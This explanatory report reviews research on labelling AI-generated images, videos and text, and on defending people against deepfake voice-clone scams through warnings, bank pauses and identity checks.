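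The broadcaster should therefore show "AI reconstruction" near the top centre throughout the video, just far enough below the edge that the app's menus do not cover it. It should also put the same words at the start of the caption and say them at the start of the soundtrack, for people who cannot see the picture.

If the person who posted the clip wanted to cause panic, he could blur the label or cover it with a "BREAKING" banner. The second platform would then have to find the invisible watermark and put its own label on the picture, where the commuter would see it without turning on the sound or opening the description.

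## Testing whether a label reduces deception

Someone can notice the words "AI reconstruction" on the dam video, understand them and still believe that a dam has burst. A designer therefore has to test belief separately from noticing and understanding. The test also has to include posts that are not fake, because a label can change what people think of those too.

### What a fair test needs

The experiments that compared "AI-Generated" with "Manipulated" and "False" used only posts that were misleading AI fakes, so a label that made people doubt everything would have got a perfect score. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *That's another doom I haven't thought about* by pairing both true and false claims with both human-made and AI images. The table gives one of their claims for each combination.

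| | True claim | False claim |
|---|---|---|
| Human-made image | Someone tried to save ballots from an arson attack in Vancouver, Washington | People have seen an unknown species in Chernobyl |
| AI image | Lady Gaga will appear in the second season of *Wednesday* | A migrant mob stormed a hospital in Birmingham, England |

A good label would lower belief in the hospital story without lowering belief in the one about Lady Gaga or raising belief in the one about Chernobyl.

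A fair test also needs a group of people who see no labels at all, because labelling some posts in a feed may change how people read the rest. Another group should see some labelling mistakes, since platforms miss many AI images and sometimes label real ones. Finally, researchers should ask about the claim ("Did a mob storm a hospital?") rather than whether AI made the picture, which the label has already answered.

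### Better judgement or more suspicion?

Suppose a label makes people believe fewer false claims. They may have become better at telling true from false, or they may simply believe less of everything. Psychologists separate the two with a measure called sensitivity, written d′. Here a "hit" means believing a true claim, and a "false alarm" means believing a false one:

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

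The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It gives 0 for 50%, 0.25 for 60%, −0.25 for 40% and −0.52 for 30%. A d′ of 0 means people believe true and false claims equally often. The figures below are invented.

| | True claims believed | False claims believed | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 60% | 40% | 0.5 |
| Label A | 50% | 30% | 0.5 |
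| Label B | 60% | 30% | 0.8 |

Both labels cut belief in false claims by ten points. Label B helped people tell true claims from false ones. Label A only made people more suspicious in general, and they still answered 60% of the questions correctly, the same as without a label.

A second measure, response bias, shows the change in suspicion. It is minus the average of the two z values, so it rises from 0 without a label to 0.26 with Label A.

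Sensitivity (d′) weights both kinds of mistake equally, but one is often worse than the other. For example, believing a fake evacuation order can do far more damage than doubting true celebrity news. A platform should therefore publish the two belief rates alongside d′.

### 1,354 people and 24 posts

In April 2025, Höltervennhoff and colleagues surveyed 1,354 people, about half from the US and half from the EU. They asked participants to identify posts containing false claims. Everyone saw the same 24 mock social media posts, six for each combination of image and claim, and said whether they believed each claim and how confident they were.

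The control group saw no labels. A second group saw "AI-Generated" in the top right corner of every AI image. For a third group, the label was missing from two of every six AI images and falsely applied to two of every six human-made images.

People rejected false claims with AI images 84.9% of the time when the image was labeled and 82.1% when it was not. But people who saw labels were less likely to believe true claims with AI images and more likely to believe false claims with human-made images.

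The table estimates the size of these side effects from the odds ratios that Höltervennhoff and colleagues publish for their statistical model. It shows the chance of a correct answer for a typical participant and a typical post. Its first row does not exactly match the percentages above because the table divides the answers by group. Rounding in the published ratios could also shift any figure by a point or two.

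| Post | No labels | Correct labels | A third of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim, AI image | 84% | 88% | 84% |
| True claim, AI image | 45% | 37% | 42% |
| False claim, human-made image | 72% | 68% | 69% |
| True claim, human-made image | 35% | 37% | 35% |

The small differences in the last row could easily be due to chance. The harm to true claims with AI images appears larger than the benefit on false ones.

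People seem to have used the labels as a shortcut, taking a label as a sign that the claim was false and no label as a sign that it was true. The labels did not make people think harder about every post, or even about the labelled ones, though the researchers had considered both possible before the survey. The labels also made no difference to how confident people felt.

Sensitivity was 0.47 in the control group and 0.41 in the two groups with labels combined. If people kept believing 22% of false claims, this small drop would mean they believed about 36% of true claims instead of 38%. The p-value was 0.046, just below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the drop is much less certain than the shift in belief between kinds of post. The survey is good evidence that labels did not improve people's judgement overall, and weaker evidence that they made it worse.

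*Transparency Is Not the Same as Truth* (Koltermann, 2026) quotes Höltervennhoff's suggestion that AI labels trigger scepticism and leave people more cautious but not more accurate. The survey only partly supports this. People doubted the labelled posts more and some of the unlabelled ones less, so their overall suspicion, measured as response bias, was about the same with and without labels.

Participants were already so suspicious that they rejected more than half of the true claims, perhaps because the researchers had asked them to look for false ones. People scrolling for fun are probably less guarded, so there could be more deception for a label to prevent in a real feed, but they may also overlook the label.

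The true claims with AI images also have a weakness. Fact-checking websites had too few suitable examples, so the researchers took posts that had spread with false captions and rewrote the captions to make them true. Some participants may have wondered why a real news story had an AI-generated picture, though that reaction may fade as AI illustrations become more common.

### What wrong labels do

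When a third of the labels were wrong, the benefit on AI fakes largely disappeared. That group's estimated 84% was the same as for people who saw no labels, and the group with correct labels did significantly better. A likely reason is that people found the unlabelled fakes more believable, which cancelled out the gain on the labelled ones.

This matters because two-thirds of the AI images in that group had a label, about twice the share of risky deepfakes that platforms labelled in the August audit. The comparison is imperfect because the experiment also put false labels on a third of the real photographs, which a platform is unlikely to do. The experiment changed missing and false labels together, so it can't show how much damage each would do alone. A better test would have one group with only missing labels and another with only false ones.

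Participants were poor at recognising these errors. In the group with correct labels, 67% said they had noticed AI images without a label, although there were none. In the group with wrong labels, the figure was 72%. Similarly, 49% of the first group and 53% of the second thought some human-made images had a false label. The wording of the questions may have encouraged people to say yes, but a platform can't use its users' impressions to measure how accurate its labels are.

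Before the survey, Höltervennhoff and colleagues held five online focus groups with 18 people from the US and the EU. Many liked the idea of AI labels, especially for protecting less experienced relatives. Half said a label would make them see the content more negatively, which fits the survey's result for true claims.

Half of the participants worried more about unlabelled AI images than about real images labelled as AI. Some reasoned that people could check a real event against other photographs. One group then thought of historical pictures and agreed that false labels could make people question events such as 9/11 or the Holocaust. A few participants had not realised that false labels were possible.

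Some participants accepted occasional mistakes by the system, while one wanted "zero error". A few said they would lose trust faster if the system missed an image that was obviously AI-generated. A platform could therefore lose credibility by missing an image that deceives nobody, even if it catches most of the dangerous ones.

Of the survey participants who had seen the labels, 76% still wanted them on real platforms and 14% did not. These figures measure demand, and a platform should not present them as evidence that the labels work.

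### The implied truth effect

Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) named the problem with unlabelled posts in *The Implied Truth Effect*. They studied fact-checkers' warnings on news headlines, which Facebook had introduced after the 2016 US election. Fact-checkers can examine only a fraction of what circulates, so a headline may lack a warning because they approved it or because they never saw it.

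The researchers used a mathematical model to show that even a perfectly rational reader would trust unmarked headlines more. Suppose that 50 of 100 headlines are true, and that fact-checkers examine 40% of the true ones and 40% of the false ones without making mistakes. They put warnings on 20 false headlines, leaving 50 true and 30 false ones unmarked. The share of unmarked headlines that are true is then 62.5%, compared with 50% before the warnings.

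In 2017 Pennycook and colleagues tested the idea on 5,271 Americans, who rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. Some participants saw the tag "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on six of the false headlines. The tag modestly lowered the perceived accuracy of those six, but these participants rated the other 18 headlines as more accurate than people who saw no tags did.

A second experiment, with 1,568 people, found the same pattern in what people would consider sharing. As a remedy, it also tested marking some true headlines "TRUE" as well as false ones "FALSE". In the example above, this would leave 30 true and 30 false headlines unmarked, so readers could no longer infer anything from a missing mark. In the experiment, the implied truth effect disappeared and even reversed slightly.

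An AI label describes only the picture. A missing label is some evidence that the picture is real, but weak evidence if the platform fails to label most AI-made pictures. If 100 of 1,000 pictures are AI-made and the platform labels 33 of them, 67 of the remaining 967 are still AI-made, so the chance that an unlabelled picture is AI-made falls only from 10% to about 7%. A missing label is even weaker evidence that the picture's caption is true.

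*Implied Authenticity Effect?* (Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, 2026) looked for this effect in Germany using Instagram-style posts. After people had seen labelled images, they found unlabelled ones slightly more authentic. The increase was about a fifth the size of the label's direct effect.

That explanation is less certain for the survey by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, in which participants believed more false claims with human-made pictures. If a missing label had reassured them, they should also have believed more true claims with human-made pictures, but there was no clear sign of that. The researchers suggest that labels may instead have drawn people's attention to AI and away from older tricks such as misleading captions. They also note that Altay and Gilardi found no such spillover when they tested AI labels on headlines.

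The remedy is harder to apply to pictures than to headlines. The nearest equivalent to a "TRUE" mark is the notice "Captured with a camera", which YouTube shows on some videos whose signed records support it. But people might think the notice also vouches for the caption. A platform should test the notice on real pictures with false captions before using it widely.

### Warnings that people believe and still ignore

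In the survey by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, the label said only that AI had made the picture. A much stronger warning tells people that a video is fake before they watch it. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments on such a warning, with 175, 275 and 223 people.

In the first two experiments, Americans watched a one-minute deepfake of John Carter, a fictional local official, admitting in a bar that he had taken a bribe. Some first read that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake". A control group watched a version in which slot machine noise covered the incriminating words. In the third experiment, people in Britain watched a fictional vegan influencer confess to eating meat.

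Participants rated how sure they were of the person's guilt, with "impossible to say" in the middle of the scale, and then explained their answer. The table shows how many thought the person was guilty and gave the video as a reason.

| Experiment | Control video | Deepfake, no warning | Deepfake, specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribe, 2022 | 12% | Not tested | 53% |
| Bribe, 2023 | 10% | 86% | 47% |
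| Eating meat, 2024 | Not tested | 88% | 56% |

In 2023 the warning reduced the share of people who relied on the confession by 39 percentage points, but about half of those who read the warning still used the fake video as evidence. Some of them had not believed the warning. But even among people who agreed that the video was a deepfake, 54% in the first experiment and 50% in the third relied on it.

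Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that the task could partly explain this. Carter was a fictional man in a fictional deepfake, so participants may have answered as they would about a film character, who can be guilty even though an actor plays him. The researchers found no sign of this confusion in participants' explanations but could not rule it out. The groups that saw the specific warning were also small, with 75, 34 and 50 people.

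*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two larger experiments in Britain, each with 1,250 people. Participants read about a hit-and-run accident. Most then watched a deepfake of a woman who said she had seen a politician driving the car, while a control group watched no video. Viewers who had read a warning thought the politician less guilty than unwarned viewers did, but guiltier than the control group did.

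In one of the experiments, a voiceover also introduced the witness as either a respected doctor or a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. Together, the warning and the bad reputation removed only about half of the effect that the doctor's video had on perceived guilt when shown without a warning. These experiments confirm the pattern, but the story was again fictional, so they don't settle the doubt about task framing.

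Spearing and colleagues suggest that if a warning removes the only account of who was driving, people may fill the gap with the accusation they have just heard. A label should therefore include what is known, for example "AI-generated video. Police have not identified the driver". These experiments have not shown that the extra sentence works, so it needs its own test.

A false warning can also make people distrust a real video. When Clark and Lewandowsky told people that the real recording of Carter was a deepfake, the share who relied on it fell from 90% to 66%. A general reminder that deepfakes exist reduced reliance on the fake video to 62%, but it did not make people better at recognising the video as fake. The reminder may have only made them doubt video in general, and Clark and Lewandowsky advise against such reminders.

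Research with real politicians avoids the problem of fictional characters. In *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, Petrova (2026) reports on experiments by Hameleers and colleagues with more than 3,000 adults in the US and the Netherlands. In the American deepfake, Nancy Pelosi seemed to sympathise with the Capitol rioters. In the Dutch one, the moderate politician Sybrand Buma gave an extreme anti-immigrant speech.

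Viewers found both videos much less believable than genuine ones, yet thought less of the politicians after watching. The damage was greatest among people who had supported the politician. A point-by-point fact-check straight after the video reduced belief in it further but did not repair the politician's reputation. The harm had mostly faded by the end of the week.

That recovery is encouraging, but the last few days before an election may matter most. The data are also from 2021, when the fakes had small visual glitches and actors imitated the voices. A test should ask people what they think of the person in the video as well as whether they believe it, and ask again a few days later.

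### Labels on text

The best sample in this research comes from a study of text, *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025). It surveyed 3,861 British adults in mid-2024, using a panel recruited from randomly chosen addresses, so the participants represent the public better than the volunteers in most online experiments.

All participants read an article about universal basic income, a proposal to pay every citizen a regular sum, on a page that looked like BBC News. For half of them, the article ended with an "AI" icon and a sentence saying that ChatGPT had generated it. The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale. It also reduced interest in the policy, but did not change support for it or general concern about misinformation.

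The effect was smaller among people who had first read a short explanation of generative AI. At the time, just over half of those asked had heard little or nothing about the technology. Labels may therefore affect ratings less now that more people are familiar with it, which is one reason not to rely on old results.

A label can also fail to make a text less persuasive. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) describes an experiment with AI-written messages about four policies, including drug imports and the pay of college athletes. According to PsyPost, 92% of participants believed the authorship label, but the messages persuaded them just as much. This is not necessarily a failure, because the quality of an argument doesn't depend on who wrote it, but it does make an authorship label a poor defence against propaganda that relies on arguments.

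The most worrying result comes from Lin and Zhang, who showed 433 people correct and incorrect science posts about food safety and disease, in the style of the Chinese platform Weibo. They found that disclosing AI use made the correct posts less credible. ScienceBlog's *AI Disclosure Labels Reduce Trust in True Science Posts* reports that the false ones gained credibility.

This is the opposite of what happened with false claims and AI images. Some readers may see AI as an expert on factual subjects, although the experiment on policy messages found no such advantage. One study of eight posts is too little evidence to conclude that labels generally make false science more credible, but it is enough reason to test health posts separately.

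### What 1,000 viewings add up to

The 2.8-point gain gives a rough estimate of how many people a label protects. If 1,000 people each saw one false post with an AI image, then at the survey's rates 179 would believe it without a label and 151 with one, so labelling every post would prevent 28 deceptions. Chance alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 12 to 44.

| Situation | Added assumption | Fewer people deceived per 1,000 viewings |
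|---|---|---|
| Every post has a label | The survey's result holds in a real feed | 28 |
| 33% of posts have one | Unlabelled posts are no more believable than before | About 9 |
| 78% of those labels are visible without a click | Hidden labels have no effect | About 7 |
| 40% of viewers notice a visible label | People who miss it gain nothing | About 3 |

The 33%, 78% and 40% are the audit and sponsored-article figures used earlier. The last row also assumes that everyone in the survey noticed the labels. If some missed them, the label's effect on people who do notice is larger, and the last row is too low.

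All the figures in the table could also be too low, because participants were unusually suspicious. The label reduced the number of people deceived by about 16%, from 179 to 151 in 1,000. If 400 in 1,000 would believe the fake in an ordinary feed, the same percentage reduction would protect about 63 people at full coverage instead of 28.

If a label prevented three deceptions per 1,000 views, a fake with 160,000 views, the median in the audit, would deceive about 480 fewer people. Displaying a label costs the platform very little, so even this small reduction could be worthwhile if the label did no harm elsewhere.

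Averaged over the two groups that saw labels, the survey estimates imply that labeling leads to about 30 more people being deceived per 1,000 viewings of false posts with human-made images, and about 50 more people wrongly rejecting the claim per 1,000 viewings of true posts with AI images. If false posts with human-made images are as common as those with AI images, the extra deception roughly cancels the 28 prevented. These estimates are rough, and the effects would probably be smaller in a real feed, where labels are rarer than in the experiment, which labeled half of the posts.

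Unlabelled AI fakes are another possible cost, because they may gain credibility from the labels on others. Let g be the number of deceptions prevented per 1,000 viewings of labelled fakes, s the number added per 1,000 viewings of unlabelled ones, and C the coverage. Labelling then reduces deception by AI fakes only if:

C × g > (1 − C) × s

Pawelczyk and colleagues found a spillover about a fifth as large as the direct effect. If the same ratio applies to belief in claims, labelling would help once coverage is above about 17%. At 33% coverage, it would prevent between five and six deceptions instead of nine.

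Results from the group with wrong labels suggest a much higher threshold. That group had 67% coverage and showed almost no gain over people who saw no labels. If missing labels alone caused this, the break-even point would be near 67%, and labeling at today's coverage would do more harm than good. The false labels in that group probably contributed, so the real threshold is likely lower. Actual coverage falls between the two threshold estimates, so nobody can say with confidence whether current AI labels reduce deception overall. The case for raising coverage is much stronger than the case for adding labels to harmless posts.

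### What to monitor after launch

A platform can answer much of this with data that outsiders don't have. If it hides labels on low-risk posts from a random group of users to measure reach, as suggested earlier, it can also ask both these users and a matching group who see the labels whether they believe a few claims.

| What to measure | How to measure it | What should cause concern |
|---|---|---|
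| Coverage | Upload known AI files and have people check random posts, counting views as well as posts | Popular fakes have labels less often than others, or get them only after most people have watched |
| False labels | Upload genuine photographs and review successful appeals | Errors cluster in one language, camera type or subject |
| Belief in AI fakes | Compare users with and without labels | No difference, or a gain that disappears after a few months |
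| Belief in other posts | Ask about true posts with AI images and false posts with real ones | Labels lower belief in the true posts or raise it in the false ones |
| Harm to people shown in fakes | Ask viewers about the person immediately and a week later | Opinions stay lower after people accept that the video is fake |
| Honest disclosure | Track how often creators declare AI use in files known to contain it | Disclosure falls after a label becomes more prominent |

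The last measure matters because a label that works well on each post could still protect fewer people in total if losing likes discourages creators from disclosing.

These comparisons need large groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in belief from 17.9% to 15.1%, a platform would need about 2,750 people in each group if each person judged one post. If only a third of the fakes had labels, the average fall would shrink to 0.9 percentage points and the platform would need about 26,000 people per group. Large platforms can manage that easily, but a small publisher would do better to test its labels in a survey where each person judges many posts.

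Before the test, the platform should write down what result would make it change the label. For example, if belief falls as much for true stories with AI illustrations as for false ones, the platform could try "AI illustration; the report is from our newsroom" on the true stories and run the comparison again.

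## Warning people in calls, private messages and chats

The tests described so far assume that a platform carries the content and can label it. Much fraud reaches people through phone calls, video meetings, private messages and chatbots, where nobody can add a label. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) mentions a finance worker who paid out $25 million after a video call with a deepfake chief financial officer.

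### Official figures on impersonation fraud

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) is one of the few official sources that count AI cases separately. In 2025 the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. This is about 4% of the $20.9 billion in total losses that AARP, an American organisation for older people, quotes from the same data. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses. "Distress" scams, in which a caller pretends to be a relative in trouble, cost victims just over $5 million.

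The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, counts a much broader group. Americans reported losing $3.5 billion in 2025 to imposters of all kinds, including fake banks and officials. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, a banking trade body, records payments that criminals trick British customers into making.

| Source | Type of fraud in 2025 | Reported losses | Are AI cases separate? |
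|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | Any complaint that mentions AI | $893 million | Yes, if the victim noticed and reported the AI |
| FBI | Distress scams | Over $5 million | Unclear, because some callers may have used no AI |
| FBI | Government impersonation | $798 million | Partly; complaints mentioning AI account for $7 million |
| FTC | All imposter scams | $3.5 billion | No |
| UK Finance | Impersonation of banks and police | £55.5 million | No |

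Adding these figures together could count some victims more than once, because one victim may complain to several bodies. The AI figures are also closer to a count of suspected AI use than of actual use. The FBI acknowledges that many victims do not realise how far AI was involved. The figures may also include scams that did not use AI, since a victim could mention AI only because the fake investment was an "AI trading" program.

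Losses are also a poor measure of how many people fraudsters contact. The FTC received more than a million imposter reports in 2025, but PaymentsJournal reports that about 80% of the people who made them lost no money. Phone and text fraud tends to cause larger losses per case than other fraud. UK Finance attributes 17% of cases but 28% of losses to telecommunications.

### Why feed labels do not transfer

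A fraudster will not label a fake, and a messaging service may drop the file's metadata. Many services also use end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender's and recipient's devices read a message, so the company's servers cannot check its contents.

Even when a message is encrypted, the app could check it for AI marks on the recipient's phone, which has to decrypt the message to display it. The content wouldn't need to be sent anywhere. Google already offers scam detection in its Messages app in more than 20 countries, according to its *Staying One Step Ahead*. A similar check for AI marks would help most with fakes that relatives forward in good faith, since a fraudster can avoid marks altogether.

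Warning people during a live call is harder still, because they have no file to open and no caption or comment to read. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, point out that most detection techniques work after the event rather than during a call. The person who answers has to judge the voice while keeping up a conversation, often a frightening one.

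### Seven minutes on the phone

Suppose a retired teacher called Ruth has a daughter, Anna, who posts cookery videos. A fraudster copies Anna's voice from one of them and phones Ruth, following the usual pattern of a distress scam.

| Time | What happens | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| The day before | The fraudster clones Anna's voice | The cloning company could demand proof that Anna agrees |
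| 0:00 | Ruth's phone shows an unknown number | Caller authentication, if Anna's real calls normally appear as verified |
| 0:10 | "Anna" sobs that she has injured someone with her car and the police have her phone | A deepfake alert, if it works within seconds; asking for an agreed phrase |
| 0:50 | A man takes over, says he is Anna's solicitor and tells Ruth to keep the matter secret | A scam warning based on what he says |
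| 2:30 | He asks for £6,000 to settle the case before it reaches court | A scam warning; hanging up and calling Anna |
| 4:00 | Ruth opens her banking app with the man still on the line | A warning and a pause from the phone or the bank |
| 6:00 | The bank finds that the account name does not match; the man has an excuse ready | A bank employee who asks Ruth what the payment is for |
| 7:00 | Ruth sends the money | Reporting it to the bank immediately |

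The cloned voice is on the line for only 40 seconds, to make Ruth believe the man posing as a solicitor, who can use his own voice for the rest of the call. A deepfake alert that needs a minute of speech would miss the clone and then correctly classify his voice as human. A warning about the request for money has much more time to work.

Acting quickly still matters after the payment. In 2025 the FBI's recovery team tried to stop 3,900 fraudulent transfers worth $1.16 billion and froze $679 million of it. Many of these were large business payments, so Ruth's chances of getting her money back could be quite different.

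### Can Ruth hear the difference?

A clone of her daughter's voice might fool Ruth, even though she would probably say she knows that voice. Barrington and colleagues tested how well people match voices, using clones of 220 speakers. In one experiment, 304 people heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. They accepted a clone as the real speaker about 80% of the time. They rarely confused two different people with similar voices, so they were not simply answering "same" every time.

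Another 300 people listened to single clips and judged whether each voice was real or AI-generated. They recognised 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices. Nobody on the phone asks Ruth to look for AI, so she is more like the people in the first experiment, who had no idea that some of the voices were artificial.

But those listeners did not know the speakers. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* notes that people have detailed, robust memories of the voices of partners and friends, so clones of those voices may be less convincing to them. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026), though, cites a study in which people who knew a professor correctly recognised the professor's cloned voice in only 37% of cases. A mother knows her daughter's voice better than students know a lecturer's, but she has probably rarely heard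 her daughter sob over a bad phone line.

Advice to listen for odd pauses or flat emotion is unlikely to help someone who gets a scam call. Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, played short scam scripts to 22 people, who correctly classified only 37.5% of the voices as human or AI. The listeners relied on pauses, filler words and emotion, all of which the AI voices imitated. The study is tiny, but *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) also finds that training people to notice such cues helps only modestly.

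Training can also make people too suspicious, so that a mother might not believe a daughter who really has crashed her car. Müller and Choong collected 35,532 judgements from 1,768 players of an online listening game and compared them with a similar game from 2021. Accuracy on fake speech was almost the same, at 71%, but accuracy on real speech had fallen from 73% to 64%. The players were volunteers and the fakes had changed, so the comparison isn't exact.

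### Live deepfake alerts

Müller and Choong's detector did better than people in the same game. It was right 94.5% of the time, but this fell to about 84% on two newer families of speech generator. The test used clean recordings, not phone calls. Müller works for Resemble AI, which sells voice technology.

Even 94.5% accuracy is too low for a detector that screens every call. Suppose Ruth answers 1,000 calls a year, one of them from a voice clone, and the detector errs equally often on real and fake voices. It would wrongly interrupt about 55 genuine calls to catch one fake. For half of its alerts to be right, it could wrongly flag only about one genuine call in 1,000.

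The phone could check only calls from unknown numbers, which would considerably reduce false alarms. Even then, some correct alerts would be unhelpful, because a clinic may use an AI voice to confirm appointments, and a person who has lost the ability to speak may use a clone of their old voice. As AI assistants make more ordinary calls, the alert "This voice is AI-generated" will become a weaker sign of dishonesty.

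A spoken notice at the start of a call has a different weakness: only honest callers will play it, and even they have a reason to avoid it. In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Luo, Tong and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to sales calls from a chatbot or a human worker. The chatbot sold as well as proficient workers when customers weren't told what it was, but telling them before the conversation cut purchases by about 80%. Automated callers should still give the notice, since people are entitled to know who they are dealing with, but listeners shouldn't take its absence as proof that a caller is human.

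### Warnings about the scam itself

Google's Scam Detection detects conversation patterns common in fraud, whether the speaker is a person or an AI. It runs on the phone, so it does not send the conversation to Google. Android Authority (2026) reported in February that the feature, previously limited to Google's Pixels, was coming to Samsung's Galaxy S26 phones.

The feature has two gaps that matter for Ruth. It is off by default, so she has to know about it before the fraudster calls. If one owner in four turned it on and it caught 80% of scam calls, it would warn people in only one scam call in five. Google also never uses it on calls with saved contacts. This protects private family conversations, but a fraudster can fake the number that a phone displays. If the call appeared to come from Anna, the feature would probably not warn Ruth.

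Google's *Use Scam Detection* states that the feature cannot catch every scam. Any such system also has a timing problem. *It Warned Me Just at the Right Moment* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a trade-off between catching more scams and warning people in time, because the software's confidence rises as it processes more of the conversation. *Before the Warning Comes Too Late* (2026) reports useful predictions before a call ends, but the researchers used scripted English dialogues with synthetic speech and did not measure how long after the fraud began the predictions came. A warning at 6:50 would count as "before the call ends" even though it would leave Ruth only ten seconds.

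Whether people act on a warning is a separate question. In *SCRIPTMIND*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) played a simulated call from a fake prosecutor to 98 people in South Korea. One group got no warning, another got a single warning when the caller asked for financial information, and a third got an explanation at every stage, including a prediction of what the caller would say next.

Kim and colleagues found that step-by-step explanations kept suspicion higher, while a single warning did not differ significantly from no warning. However, average suspicion with a single warning was closer to the average with explanations than to the average without a warning. When the caller asked for financial information, suspicion averaged 5.23 without a warning, 6.00 with one and 6.27 with explanations. At the next stage, the averages were 4.43, 5.63 and 5.73. One well-timed warning may therefore provide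 most of the benefit, though a larger experiment would have to confirm this.

The prediction is still a clever idea because "He will now tell you to keep this secret" gives Ruth something she can check within seconds and is harder for the man to explain away. But participants knew that the caller might be a scammer. The researchers also measured suspicion, not payments, and a frightened parent could be very suspicious and pay anyway.

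### Warnings from the bank

The bank can interrupt when Ruth is about to lose money, without knowing anything about the voice. UK Finance recorded 29,406 cases of bank and police impersonation in 2021 and 6,016 in 2025, a fall of 80%. It says publicity campaigns and warnings during payments are the likely cause.

This is encouraging but not proof. Criminals may have moved to easier frauds, and losses to investment scams rose by 40% in 2025. UK Finance expects warnings to work less well on investment scams, because a victim who trusts the investment will usually pay anyway. Ruth's case is in between, because she has no doubts about her daughter but has never heard of the man or his account.

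Google and several banks have combined the two approaches. When someone opens a participating financial app while sharing their screen on a call with an unsaved number, the phone shows a warning and makes them wait 30 seconds before continuing. Google's *Android expands pilot for in-call scam protection for financial apps* says the pause is meant to break the "spell" of urgency. Google first tried the feature with the British banks Monzo, NatWest and Revolut. Android Authority's *Android's in-call scam protection goes live in the US* (2025) repeats Google's statement that the British pilot helped thousands of users. Outsiders can't judge how well the warning works without knowing how many people saw it and paid anyway.

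Ruth would not see that warning, because the man never asked her to share her screen. Banks could extend the pause to any large first payment to a new account during a call, and show a warning with specific instructions: "Has someone on the phone asked for this money? Hang up and call your relative on the number you normally use." A general notice about fraud is easier to ignore, and a fraudster can prepare her for it by saying the bank "always shows that".

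### Checking the person

Ruth wants to know whether the caller is really Anna, and caller authentication is meant to tell her. Some phone networks already sign calls to show that the caller has the right to use the number. This makes faked numbers harder to use, but it doesn't identify the person holding the phone, and a fraudster can get a properly registered number.

*CallShield* (2026) describes a research system that checks more. Anna and Ruth share a secret key in advance, and Anna's phone hides a code based on that key in the sound of her voice during the call. Ruth's phone reads the code and confirms that the call comes from Anna's device. The code is an audio watermark, the same technique companies use to mark AI content, but here it marks a real person's voice. The system needs no changes to the phone network.

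The system works only for people who set it up beforehand, and Anna could not use it from a borrowed phone. Ruth should therefore treat a missing code as a reason to check, not as proof of fraud. A thief with Anna's unlocked phone might pass the test.

Ruth can do a similar check without any technology by hanging up and calling Anna's usual number. The FTC likewise advises people who get texts demanding unpaid road tolls to contact the toll agency through a number or website they know is real. A criminal could defeat this check by taking over Anna's number, but the FBI received only 971 complaints about such "SIM swaps" in 2025, out of more than a million complaints. More commonly, Anna may not answer, and Ruth may think this is because the police have her phone, as the fraudster said. Ruth should then try Anna's partner, a friend or her workplace.

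An agreed phrase works even when Anna is calling from a stranger's phone. The family should choose something that does not appear online, and Ruth should ask for it without giving a hint. People may forget the phrase in a panic, and a skilled fraudster will say that Anna is too upset to remember it. Families can practise it on ordinary calls once or twice a year. Little direct evidence seems to exist on how many families have a phrase or how often it stops a payment, so the case for it rests mainly on reasoning. It costs nothing, works however good the voice clone is, and lets a real daughter prove who she is.

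### What a target needs to know

Signals about AI, identity and fraud answer different questions, as five possible calls to Ruth show.

| Call | AI voice? | Is the caller who they claim to be? | Fraud? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna calls from a friend's phone | No | Yes | No |
| Anna has lost her voice and uses a clone of it | Yes | Yes | No |
| A clinic's AI assistant confirms an appointment | Yes | Yes | No |
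| A man pretends to be from Ruth's bank | No | No | Yes |
| A fraudster uses Anna's cloned voice | Yes | No | Yes |

If Ruth hung up on every AI voice and trusted every human one, she would make the right choice in only two of the five calls. Checking each caller's identity would give her the right answer in all five. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) explains that a voice alone can't establish identity because it can sound convincingly like someone without having come from that person. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) concludes that companies can no longer rely on a familiar voice or face without further verification.

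Identity checks have limits too. Confirming the name on an account does not help when the victim is paying the account they intended to pay but the goods, investment or relationship are false. The victim then needs a warning about the fraud. Purchase, investment, romance and advance-fee scams work this way, and they accounted for about three-quarters of the losses that UK Finance recorded from payments people were tricked into making.

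The best argument for AI alerts is that they could arrive first. An alert at 0:20 might make Ruth doubt the voice before the man has said a word. A phone could get this benefit with fewer false alarms by using signs of a synthetic voice as one input to its scam detector. It could then show Ruth a single message: "This may not be Anna. Call her back before you send money." If the voice is synthetic but the call is only about an appointment, the phone doesn't need to interrupt.

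AI use matters more when a recording is itself the evidence. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* describes a fake recording in which a Maryland school principal seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks. He was placed on leave and needed police protection at home. Colleagues who received the recording in a private message needed to know whether it was real, and they could not find out by phoning him, because he would deny the remarks even if he had made them.

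### Telling people that they are talking to a chatbot

Chatbot notices are mostly for honest services, since a fraudster's chatbot will claim to be human. Companies usually have to tell people when they are talking to AI, unless it is obvious. The simplest way is to show a notice before the first reply. Everyone sees it there, but it may have scrolled off the screen by the time the user asks something important.

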